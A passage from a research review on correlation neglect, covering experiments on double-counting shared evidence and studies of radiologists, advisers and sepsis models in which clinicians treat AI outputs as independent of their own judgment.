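In the study by Kong and colleagues, the online workers and the language models had the same questions, so a list of inputs would suggest complete overlap, yet every estimate of λ was below 1/2. In the study's model, overlap depends on whether the worker and the AI system reason in the same way, for instance by both following the standard textbook derivation.

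A list of a model's inputs can also hide overlap when one of them, such as a test order, reflects the clinician's own suspicion. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) shows mathematically that such an input can improve a model's predictions even when the output adds nothing to the clinician's assessment.

### What if many outcomes are missing?

Selective labels affect every method here except the comparison of lists. Suppose an analyst studies missed court dates among released defendants only. Judges presumably released some people with high scores because they saw something reassuring in the courtroom. These people are less likely to miss court than others with the same score, so the score looks less predictive than it is. A regression will tend to understate what the score adds and overstate the overlap. The same bias can enter an estimate of decision value, because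 the analyst must train the prediction programs on the same released defendants.

The problem is worse if the only record of the judge's view is the decision to release or detain. Outcomes are known only for released defendants, who all received the same decision, so a regression can't estimate what the judge's view adds. The matched-pair test fails too, because a useful pair would need outcomes for one released and one detained defendant.

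Medical data can have the same gap. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a label based on the final diagnosis exists only for patients who had the test. In the chest X-ray study, the blood tests probably came mostly from patients whose doctors had some reason to order them, so the results may not apply to everyone who has an X-ray.

The study of gut bleeding avoids much of this problem. A specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients were readmitted. But if being in hospital makes urgent treatment more likely, an admission partly causes the outcome it is supposed to predict, and the doctors look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that affect outcomes.

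*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions an analyst needs to get a single estimate when some outcomes are missing. First, every kind of case must have some chance of having its outcome observed. Second, among cases with the same recorded facts, whether the outcome is observed must be unrelated to what it would be. If judges act on relevant information that nobody recorded, which is the private information the analyst wants to measure, the second assumption fails and the data give only a range of possible values.

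Comparing judges can narrow the range of estimates for how many detained defendants would have missed court if released. In New York, which judge hears a case is close to random within a given courtroom and shift. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them miss court. If she had released all 100, between 18 and 28 would have missed it. A strict judge with a similar mix of cases releases 60 of 100, and 9 of them miss court. Between 9 and 19 of the 40 people she detained would therefore have missed court if released. Without the comparison to the lenient judge, the range would be 0 to 40.

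Rambachan and Ludwig used bounds of this kind to study the 25 judges with the most cases, and concluded that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court. They allowed for any private information the judges might have had, but had to assume which recorded facts, such as age or the seriousness of the charge, could make a judge more or less willing to accept the same risk. Without such an assumption, any pattern of decisions could be consistent with accurate predictions.

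## Do people notice when two sources share their evidence?

The models assume that people ignore overlap or allow for only part of it. Experimenters can test this by creating evidence with a known amount of overlap and comparing participants' answers with the correct ones. In the best-known experiment, many participants double-counted the shared evidence. In a more recent one, which used moving images instead of numbers, participants gave the evidence close to the correct weights.

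### How many items are in the container?

Enke and Zimmermann asked volunteers, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held, and paid them more the closer they came. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. These estimates were right on average, but their random errors had a standard deviation of half the true number.

One group saw A's estimate directly and the other three through "intermediaries", programs that passed them on unchanged. For the second group, each intermediary instead reported the average of A's estimate and that of B, C or D. In one task, the container held 10 items and participants saw these numbers:

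| Source | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Computer A | 12 | 12 |
| Intermediary for B | 9 | 10.5 |
| Intermediary for C | 10 | 11 |
| Intermediary for D | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 7.75 | 9.88 |

Members of the second group could recover the original estimates of B, C and D by doubling each one's report and subtracting A's 12. This gives 2 × 10.5 − 12 = 9 for B, 2 × 11 − 12 = 10 for C and 2 × 6 − 12 = 0 for D. Both groups therefore had the same information, and the best answer for both was 7.75. Averaging the second group's numbers gives 9.88, because A's estimate then has a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

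The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, always in the direction expected from double counting. At the standard rate of pay, the second group earned about €2.70 less per person, a loss of almost half the average payment for accuracy. Double counting made people's estimates follow A's errors too closely, but it did not make them too high or too low on average. With the weights above, someone who always averaged the reports would have an average squared error 75% larger than necessary.

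Enke and Zimmermann also scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 1 (a plain average of the reports). The second group's score was 0.38 higher on average, but few people scored near the average. Most either allowed for the overlap almost fully or ignored it almost completely, and those with better school grades and reasoning-test results tended to do better. A hospital that measured only its doctors' average score could wrongly conclude that they had all partly noticed the overlap.

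### What reduced the error?

The participants had not simply misunderstood the instructions. They saw a diagram of how the numbers arose, and they had to work out what the intermediaries would report in an example before they could start. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on each task but did not reduce the error.

Simplifying the task to two computers and one intermediary eliminated the error, although this version was very easy because the intermediary's report was itself the right answer. Enke and Zimmermann then added two more messages based on the same two computers, A and B. One repeated A's estimate, and the other averaged the two estimates, with three times as much weight on A's. The right answer was still on the screen and the calculation was no harder, but the error score rose by 0.34, nearly as much as the difference between the two original groups.

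Drawing attention to the overlap also helped. In one test, 47 people did some tasks with the original estimates and some with the averaged ones, and were told each time which kind they had. The error score in the averaged tasks fell from 0.54 to 0.29. A written hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did had a similar effect. Most people could evidently do the arithmetic but had not realised they needed to.

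Feedback was less useful. In another version, participants traded assets whose value they had to estimate from the same kinds of messages. They learned the true value after every round and could see others' bids, but they kept double counting, which made market prices too high or too low. One reason may be that it is hard to learn the right method from outcomes when evidence is noisy. In four of the ten container tasks, including the one above, the plain average happened to be closer to the truth than the correct calculation.

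### An experiment in which people were nearly right

Tardiff, Kang and Gold (2025), in *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, showed 100 online participants pairs of stars on a horizontal line, with a new pair every fifth of a second. Participants decided whether the stars came from a source on the left or on the right, and could answer whenever they were ready. Each star's position was that of the source plus a random error. In some trials the two errors in a pair were positively correlated, so the second star partly repeated the information from the first. In others the errors were unrelated, or tended to go in opposite directions and cancel out. The correlation changed from trial to trial without warning.

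The correct weight for a pair of stars is proportional to 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Compared with a pair at the same positions whose errors are unrelated, a pair deserves 62.5% of the weight when the correlation is 0.6 and 250% when it is −0.6. The researchers adjusted the distance between the two possible sources so that, on average, a pair carried the same amount of evidence whatever the correlation. People who weighed the stars correctly would therefore be equally fast and accurate in all conditions, while people who ignored the correlation would answer too soon when it was positive and too late when it was negative.

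Accuracy did not depend on the correlation, and participants answered only a little sooner when it was positive. Tardiff and colleagues fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. The fit suggests that participants adjusted for the correlation but somewhat underestimated it. In the fit, they treated a correlation of 0.6 as if it were about 0.46, which gave each pair roughly 10% too much weight, compared with 60% if they had ignored the correlation.

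### Why did the two experiments turn out so differently?

Feedback and practice during the session did not seem to improve participants' estimates of the correlation, which were about as good in the first half of the 768 trials with the stars as in the second. Knowing where the overlap comes from is not enough to prevent double counting either. The participants in Bonn had a full explanation of it and many still double counted, whereas nobody told the people watching the stars anything about correlations.

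Tardiff and colleagues think the main difference is between seeing and calculating. The visual system may register correlations without people being aware of it, while a problem stated in numbers requires people to recognise the overlap and know how to account for it. Tardiff and colleagues also cite a 2023 investment study by Laudenbach, Ungeheuer and Weber, in which people neglected the correlation between two assets less after watching samples of their returns. This suggests that experience of how two sources vary together can help even outside simple visual tasks.

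The tasks also required different corrections. Both stars in a pair should always get equal weight, so overlap changes only how long a person should keep watching. In the container task, people had to give one source much less weight than it appeared to deserve. No experiment has varied one of these features alone, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### Agreement makes people confident

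Studies of advisers who share information come closer to the situation of a professional with a risk score. *Aggregation of Opinions Based on Correlated Cues and Advisors* (Budescu and Yu, 2007) reports three studies in which people's confidence did not change with how strongly the advisers' cues were correlated. It depended mostly on how predictable the event seemed, how far the advisers agreed and how confident the advisers said they were. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2008) found that people made more accurate judgments from independent opinions but were more confident in judgments based on dependent ones.

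Overconfidence also depends on how people combine opinions. *To Bayes or Not to Bayes* (Budescu and Yu, 2006) compared people's judgments with two rules, one that averages the advisers' probabilities and one that combines them as if the advisers were independent. People's judgments were usually closer to the average, but they moved towards the second rule when the advisers gave extreme forecasts and agreed with each other.

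In the example of the two flags, averaging would leave the probability of disease at 6.5%, while treating the flags as independent would raise it to 83.1%. Averaging protects people against false confidence here, but they seem to average less when advisers agree strongly, which is when overlapping advice is most likely to mislead them.

People can give overlapping evidence too much weight or too little. In experiments by Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, participants overvalued signals with a moderate or strong correlation but undervalued those with a weak one. Correlation neglect alone cannot explain the undervaluing. Hossain and Okui show that this can happen if people also believe that signals are more precise than they are.

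Researchers have studied repetition mainly with news and social media. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found in four experiments that people were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports relied on a single source as when they drew on independent ones. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, tested whether this was because such studies usually show only three or four reports. They showed people up to ten invented posts in favour of genetically modified crops, which quoted either a different expert each time or the same one. Confidence rose by a similar amount in both groups over the first four posts, then kept rising only in the group that saw different experts. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, gave much the same result.

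People can notice that a source is repeating itself, but it may take them a while. The results may somewhat overstate this ability, because the researchers excluded participants who misremembered which experts they had seen (19 out of 151 in the first experiment). Some people may also have a reason for giving weight to repetition, since participants in earlier studies by the same group often took frequent citation as a sign that an expert was especially credible.

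### When the adviser is an AI system

Experiments with AI advisers have so far revealed more about how people respond to agreement between advisers than about whether they notice shared evidence. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from panels of AI systems in three tasks. Larger panels brought no further gains, and strong agreement within a panel led people to rely too much on its advice.

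The arithmetic of the two flags extends to unanimous panels. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give a formula for independent advisers who are each right with the same probability p when two answers are possible. If K of them agree, the probability that they are right is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K)

If three advisers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make their errors independently, they are right about 93% of the time when they all agree. If the second and third always repeat the first, they are still right only 70% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues did not test how users respond to such agreement.

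Kong and colleagues' study of online workers is a more direct test, because it estimates both the overlap and how people treat it. In their model, workers who ignore overlap completely give their own evidence full weight and weight all AI systems equally. Workers' actual weights did not fit this pattern, so Kong and colleagues reject complete neglect. They could not tell how much of the overlap workers noticed, partly because there was so little of it. One method put λ at about 0.20 for mathematics, 0.04 for physics and close to zero for moral reasoning. The rejection may be less secure than it looks, because the researchers measured workers' own evidence by their stated confidence. If that measure is noisy, workers will appear to give their own evidence less weight than they really do.

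Neither experiment varied how much evidence a person and an AI system shared while keeping the system's accuracy the same. That would be the closest equivalent to what Enke and Zimmermann did with computers and intermediaries.

### Would trained professionals do the same?

The laboratory results give some reason to expect professionals to double-count evidence. Neither higher stakes nor a clear explanation of where the numbers came from prevented it in Bonn. A hospital or court therefore can't assume that its staff will allow for overlap just because the work is important and the manual lists the tool's inputs. The studies of advisers also suggest that professionals will become more confident when a score agrees with their view, whether or not it adds new information.

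The size of the error is harder to predict. A professional with one score has only two opinions to combine, as in the simple version of the container task, where the error disappeared. But the participants in Bonn could work out exactly what each source had contributed. A radiologist can't subtract her own impression from a program's score, so even if she recognises the overlap, she has to guess how much to allow for it. One of the two opinions is also her own, and if she gives the program too little weight, as the online workers did, this may hide or offset double counting.

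Direct experience seems to have helped the people watching the stars, so it might help professionals too. But all the stars in a trial came from the same source, so pairs that kept landing close together were a sign of shared errors. Professionals don't get that sign. A doctor, for example, sees one pair of opinions per patient, and the truth changes from patient to patient. She can recognise shared errors only if she learns how her cases turned out, and judges and child-protection workers often never learn how theirs did.

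## Do radiologists treat an AI reading as independent of their own?

The most direct test on professionals is an experiment with 227 radiologists. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI program's readings of chest X-rays did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although the program alone was more accurate than most of them. In the model that best fits their answers, radiologists wrongly treat the AI's reading as independent of their own (correlation neglect) and give it too little weight (automation neglect).

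### How the experiment worked

The radiologists read the X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's health system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that interpret scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 were on the staff of a Vietnamese hospital group. For each possible finding, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity, in which part of the lung looks cloudy, and cardiomediastinal abnormality, which concerns the heart and the middle of the chest.

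Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 program called CheXpert, used only the X-ray, so the history gave radiologists information that the AI lacked.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists each assessed 60 patients once, 15 under each of four conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the cases. The gaps seem to have been long enough, because radiologists' answers did not shift towards the AI readings they had seen in the previous session. In the third, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and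 then again with it. This version does not rely on forgetting, but radiologists can change an answer just because they have looked at the X-ray a second time.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, and doctors order the existing tests only for some patients, so selective labels are a problem here too. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital, to read every case with its history and estimate the probability of each finding. A finding counts as present if the average of the five estimates is above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

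### What did the AI readings change?

The researchers compared accuracy using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best formula for combining the AI's reading with a radiologist's would have scored 0.88, so each reading contained useful information that the other lacked.

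When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their own probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. But their average distance from the panel's answer, 0.226 with the X-ray alone, stayed about the same (it rose by 0.003, within the margin of error). The clinical history reduced that distance by 0.009, or 4.0%. The researchers offered some participants, chosen at random, the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference.

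The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The radiologists became more accurate when the AI's probability was close to zero and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The AI also improved their accuracy when their unaided probability was in the middle, and reduced it when they were already confident that a finding was absent.

Scoring radiologists by their distance from the panel's answer penalises honest doubt. If 30% of a group of patients have a finding, a radiologist who always answers 0% is off by 0.30 on average, while one who always answers 30% is off by 0.42. An uncertain AI reading could therefore worsen a radiologist's score just by making her less sure. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because wrong decisions about treatment or follow-up also became more common when the AI was uncertain, and the researchers estimate that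 correct use of the AI would have improved accuracy even on this measure.

### Telling neglect from distrust

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues described their answers with an equation:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's reading) + d × log odds from her own reading

If b and d are both 1 and the likelihood ratio is correct, this is Bayes' rule. The radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading if b is smaller than d, and too much if b is larger.

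The test for neglect compares two ways of calculating the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the AI gives a certain reading to patients with the finding than to patients without it. The first ratio is calculated across all patients. The second is calculated only among patients who look alike to this radiologist, and it is the correct one because it leaves out what she already knows. In the middle case of the two flags, where the program often repeated the doctor's false alarms, the first ratio was 70 and the second was 1.7. The researchers fitted the equation with each ratio and checked which version came closer to the radiologists' actual answers.

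Calculating the correct ratio requires data on what each radiologist thought without the AI. The researchers trained a prediction program on the radiologists' unaided probabilities, the AI's probabilities and the panel's answers. They used data from only the 68 radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without the AI. Because a radiologist may judge the same X-ray a little differently on another day, they corrected for this noise using other radiologists' readings of the same case. They assumed that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything she has in common with the AI.

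### Which mistake can make advice harmful?

Giving the AI too little weight can't explain why it made some answers worse. Suppose a radiologist uses the correct likelihood ratio and gives her own reading full weight, but gives the AI's reading less than it deserves. Her estimate moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If it still crosses the threshold for treatment, the correct estimate would cross it too. She will miss some changes to her treatment decision that she should have made, but correct use of the AI would also have led to every change she does make.

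Ignoring the overlap between her reading and the AI's can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have a finding and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance. That is twice the average, so among all patients it is evidence for the finding, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. But the radiologist has already put this patient's chance at 40%, and the AI usually gives a higher number to patients who look like this to her and do have the finding. For her, 30% is therefore slight evidence against the finding. If the correct likelihood ratio is 0.8, her estimate should fall from 40% to 35%. If she ignores the overlap, it rises to 62%. If she also gives the AI a weight of only 0.26, it rises to 46%, which is a smaller mistake but still in the wrong direction.

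The radiologists' answers show this pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, their average probability rose after they saw it, although using the AI correctly would have lowered it. They did lower their probabilities when the AI's was close to zero, so a general preference for raising probabilities, perhaps from fear of being sued over a missed disease, probably doesn't explain the rise.

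### The estimates

Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of the equation. The J-statistic measures how badly each one fits, so lower is better.

| What the likelihood ratio allows for | b | d | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the radiologist already thinks (neglect) | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Her own reading of the same finding | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Her own and the AI's readings of all findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

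The version with neglect fits far better, and a formal test rejects each of the others in its favour. The proof that underweighting is harmless requires d to be 1. d is almost exactly 1 in the two versions without neglect, so neither can explain the cases in which the AI did harm.

Here too, radiologists' distrust of the AI partly offsets their neglect of the overlap between its reading and their own. With b at 0.26, a radiologist treats a likelihood ratio of 70 as if it were about 3, which is much closer to the correct 1.7.

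### Sorting the readings into three groups

The theory also predicts where the AI will help and where it will hurt. For every unaided reading, the researchers calculated what would happen if the radiologist ignored the overlap and gave the AI full weight. They then measured how her distance from the panel's answer changed when she saw the AI's reading. Negative numbers are improvements.

| What ignoring the overlap would do | Share of readings | Real change | Model with neglect | Model without neglect | Correct use |
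|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move her the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 | −0.143 | −0.208 |
| Move her the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 | −0.008 | −0.010 |
| Move her the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 | −0.060 | −0.085 |

Weighted by group size, the actual changes add up to about +0.002, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference. Using the AI correctly would have reduced the average distance by about 0.077, or roughly a third.

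Only the model with neglect correctly predicts the direction of the changes in all three groups. It is much worse at predicting their size. It accounts for about a fifth of the improvement in the first group and almost none of the harm in the second, so other factors probably contributed.

Part of the pattern may be due to chance. If a radiologist misjudges an X-ray through a momentary slip, the AI's reading will look very informative next to hers, and the case will probably fall into the first group. She might have corrected some of these slips on a second reading even without the AI. Similarly, some unaided readings in the second group may have been close to the right answer by luck, and a second reading of those X-rays would tend to be worse.

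### How secure is the finding?

Agarwal and colleagues registered their plans for the experiment in advance, but not the procedure for estimating and comparing the models. This leaves more room for choices that happen to favour one result. The version with neglect also did best when they included all the findings for which the AI gave a probability (7.36 against 31.76 and 32.62), which is somewhat reassuring.

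The researchers compared only two possibilities, that radiologists ignore the overlap completely or that they allow for it correctly. They did not test whether radiologists partly allow for it, as participants in some of the laboratory experiments did. The result therefore means that the radiologists' behaviour was closer to complete neglect than to correct use, though some of them may have partly allowed for the overlap.

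The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the evidence for correlation neglect. People often state probabilities that are too high or too low, so the researchers repeated the analysis after replacing the radiologists' unaided probabilities with the actual frequency of the finding. The version with neglect still fitted best, but the weight on the AI's reading (b) rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologists' own reading (d) fell to 0.64. By that estimate, radiologists gave the two readings nearly equal weight.

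The panel's answers are also expert opinions, which can be wrong. When the other participants' readings were the standard instead, the AI was better than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. An AI that correctly disagrees with most radiologists would count as wrong under either standard. The history brought radiologists closer to the answers of the Mount Sinai panel, which had read the histories, but not to the readings of participants who had seen only the X-ray. The history could still have made radiologists more accurate, because a standard set without it can't measure that improvement.

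The radiologists read in the instructions that the AI used only the X-ray, and they had to answer a true-or-false question about this correctly before they could begin. They also saw 50 examples of its readings. Like the participants in Bonn, they knew where the overlap came from but mostly did not correct for it. However, nobody told them how large it was or what to do about it.

Agarwal and colleagues do not establish why the radiologists made these mistakes. The radiologists may have reasoned badly about information they understood, or reasoned well from a mistaken belief about the AI, such as that it picks up on quite different features of an X-ray than they do. Their answers would look the same in both cases, but training in probability would help only in the first.

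### A rival account of how people update

The equation itself may have the wrong functional form. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw an AI recommendation indicating only whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could then revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of answers.

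When a person is nearly certain, multiplying her odds by a modest likelihood ratio changes the probability only slightly. If she gives something a 2% chance and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, she should raise it to about 6%. Participants instead changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident answer, and hardly changed them when it agreed with a fairly confident one. On average, people who put the chance that someone was over 21 above about 62% did not raise it when the AI agreed.

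Agreement with the AI did not make these people more confident, which it would have done if they were double counting. It should have made them at least somewhat more confident, because their judgments and the AI's were only weakly correlated.

An odds equation like the one for the radiologists, with neglect built in, explained 42% of the predictable variation in the participants' combined answers. Two other rules each explained more than 90%. In one of them, a person ignores a recommendation that fits what she already thinks, and otherwise moves part of the way towards the nearest probability that would fit the recommendation. But when Kovach and colleagues fitted the three rules to each participant separately, the odds equation was the best for 38% of participants, a larger share than for either of the other rules.

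Kovach and colleagues also reexamined the radiologists' data and found suggestive signs of the same habit. When the AI gave a fairly definite probability, radiologists changed their estimates most if it contradicted their own confident reading. However, Agarwal and colleagues had tried a more flexible equation and found that it implied much the same decisions. Radiologists also see a probability and not just a verdict, which may encourage them to weigh the AI's reading more finely.

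Kovach and colleagues explain why neglect is so hard to test. If the AI's likelihood ratio can take any value for each image a person sees, then some set of ratios will justify almost any change of mind. Researchers can test for neglect only if they establish the correct ratios separately, as Agarwal and colleagues tried to do with their prediction program. The experiment found losses when the AI was uncertain, and this result doesn't depend on the equation, but the conclusion that neglect caused them is an inference from the model.

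### Do some radiologists use AI better than others?

About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of their data by Feiyang Yu and colleagues, which found that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-analysed the data on all 227 radiologists and added a measure of how well they knew their own ability, the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy. Among radiologists who were equally accurate without the AI, a gap one standard deviation smaller went with an extra gain of about 0.5 percentage points from using it. Among radiologists who knew their own ability equally well, the less accurate ones gained more.

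These are small effects on a small average gain. Across 15 findings, most of which were absent in most patients, accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61%. In a subsample of 140 radiologists, neither association was statistically significant. Martin's result fits the idea that people use advice better when they know how reliable their own opinion is, but it doesn't directly show whether they notice overlap.

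Experience may matter more in other tasks. In the Singapore study *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, AI raised the accuracy of junior residents by 3.1 percentage points and senior residents by 4.3. The consultants' gain of 1.6 points could be due to chance.

### Do newer systems give the same result?

Several studies of newer systems have found that AI makes radiologists more accurate. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), readers of bedside chest X-rays did better at every level of experience when AI had filled in a draft report for them, and novices gained most. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), written by the developers of a mammography program, reports that radiologists using the program did better than either the radiologists or the program alone. In that test of only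 six radiologists, on a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, senior radiologists rose from 51.1% to 55.0% with the program and mid-level ones from 46.1% to 56.4%, while the program alone scored 52.9%.

Other studies found that radiologists made too little use of the AI. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without the condition. Eleven radiologists scored 0.698 alone and 0.743 with the AI, but the AI alone scored 0.824. When the AI received the radiologists' input instead, it scored 0.841. This gain over the AI alone is small, but it suggests the radiologists knew something the AI did not.

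Radiologists may also accept an AI's all-clears more readily than its alarms. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a bowel obstruction in children. The AI caught 81.7% of cases. The radiologists caught 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it, so its alarms did not help them find more. But they correctly cleared 93% of healthy children with the AI, up from 77.1% without it. A single weight on the AI's evidence, like b in the equation, can't describe different responses to alarms and all-clears.

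In mammography, by contrast, some experiments have found strong automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

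A July 2026 study had a similar result. Radiologists typically caught 71% of cancers on their own but 39% when the AI had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The AI was wrong unusually often in the test set. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that, of 60 mammograms, the AI missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in 14.

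Such experiments can't show whether radiologists trust AI too much in general, because giving any weight to a wrong suggestion does harm, even if that weight would be best across all cases. Eye tracking in the 2026 study showed that radiologists looked less carefully when the AI had flagged nothing, which reduces the evidence they collect themselves. The updating equation leaves this problem out, because it assumes that a radiologist sees the same things in the image with or without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of such haste, since their radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI.

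The studies of newer systems measure accuracy or reliance, not whether radiologists allow for the evidence they share with the AI. They show an average benefit for some tools and tasks, unlike the 227-radiologist experiment, but they neither confirm nor contradict that experiment's explanation for finding none.

Radiologists may also give an AI more weight once they are used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at a large American health system that introduced an AI tool from 2019 onwards. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the tool flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right or become more deferential. The study does not establish whether their diagnoses became more accurate. Either way, growing trust would make correlation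 neglect more harmful wherever distrust has limited its effect.

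## When does a clinical tool return the clinician's own suspicion?

An X-ray looks the same whether or not the radiologist who reads it is worried, but much of the rest of a hospital record exists only because someone was worried. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues use the term "clinician-initiated data" for test orders, prescriptions, referrals and diagnoses that are not routine for that kind of patient. The decision to order a blood test in the middle of the night is clinician-initiated, though the test's result is not. If a program learns from such orders and warns the doctor who placed them, she gets her own suspicion back as if it were a second opinion.

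### From a blood culture to an alert

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the best-studied case. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of it. The model recalculated its score every few minutes, and antibiotics were among its inputs. Here is how an invented patient might set it off:

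1. At 2:00 pm a doctor finds the patient feverish and confused. She puts the chance of sepsis at 30%, and orders an antibiotic and a blood culture to look for bacteria.
2. At 2:20 the model recalculates. The patient's pulse and temperature have barely changed, but the record now contains an antibiotic. The score rises from 5 to 7, and the hospital's threshold for an alert is 6.
3. The alert appears on the doctor's screen.
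4. At 2:50 new laboratory results complete the formal criteria for sepsis.

An evaluator who checks only whether the alert came before the formal criteria will count it as a correct warning, half an hour early. But if the antibiotic alone pushed the score over the threshold, the alert has a likelihood ratio of 1 for this doctor, and her estimate should stay at 30%.

A test order can also affect a model's risk score after the clinician's suspicion has gone. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a clinician who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. A model that relies on the order may still rate the patient as high-risk. If the clinician then orders more tests to find out why, those orders may raise the score again.

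### How much does an order reveal?

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) covered 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of 272 kinds of laboratory test, having had the test, whatever its result, was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later, after allowing for age, sex and race. Usually the patients who had the test were more likely to die. The 22 exceptions included cholesterol tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

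The researchers then compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. It was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 tests where either one helped. Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order this test at 4 am unless they think the patient is ill.

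Doctors' suspicion explains only part of this pattern. Patients tested in the early morning are also much more likely to be inpatients than those tested in the afternoon, and some laboratory values vary naturally over the day. For most tests, the best prediction used both the result and the timing. An order is therefore evidence about a patient, and it is redundant only for someone who already knows why the doctor placed it.

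Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' models used billing data, so they show how well a program can perform without any test results. The first day's bill might list two troponin tests, which doctors order when they suspect a heart attack, but not whether the troponin was raised. The table compares the models' AUCs (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect ranking) with those of published models that used full records.

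| Outcome | Billing data only | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The comparison is rough, because the full-record models came from two hospitals and the billing models from 973. The billing models also used each patient's age, insurance and type of admission. A version with only such details captured most of the predictive signal, so the first day's orders can account for only part of the 0.89.

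### What was left of the first Epic model?

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examines how much clinicians can learn from a sepsis model before they act. The study tested the first version of Epic's model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, and patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of them. It counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

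| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the formal criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians' first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

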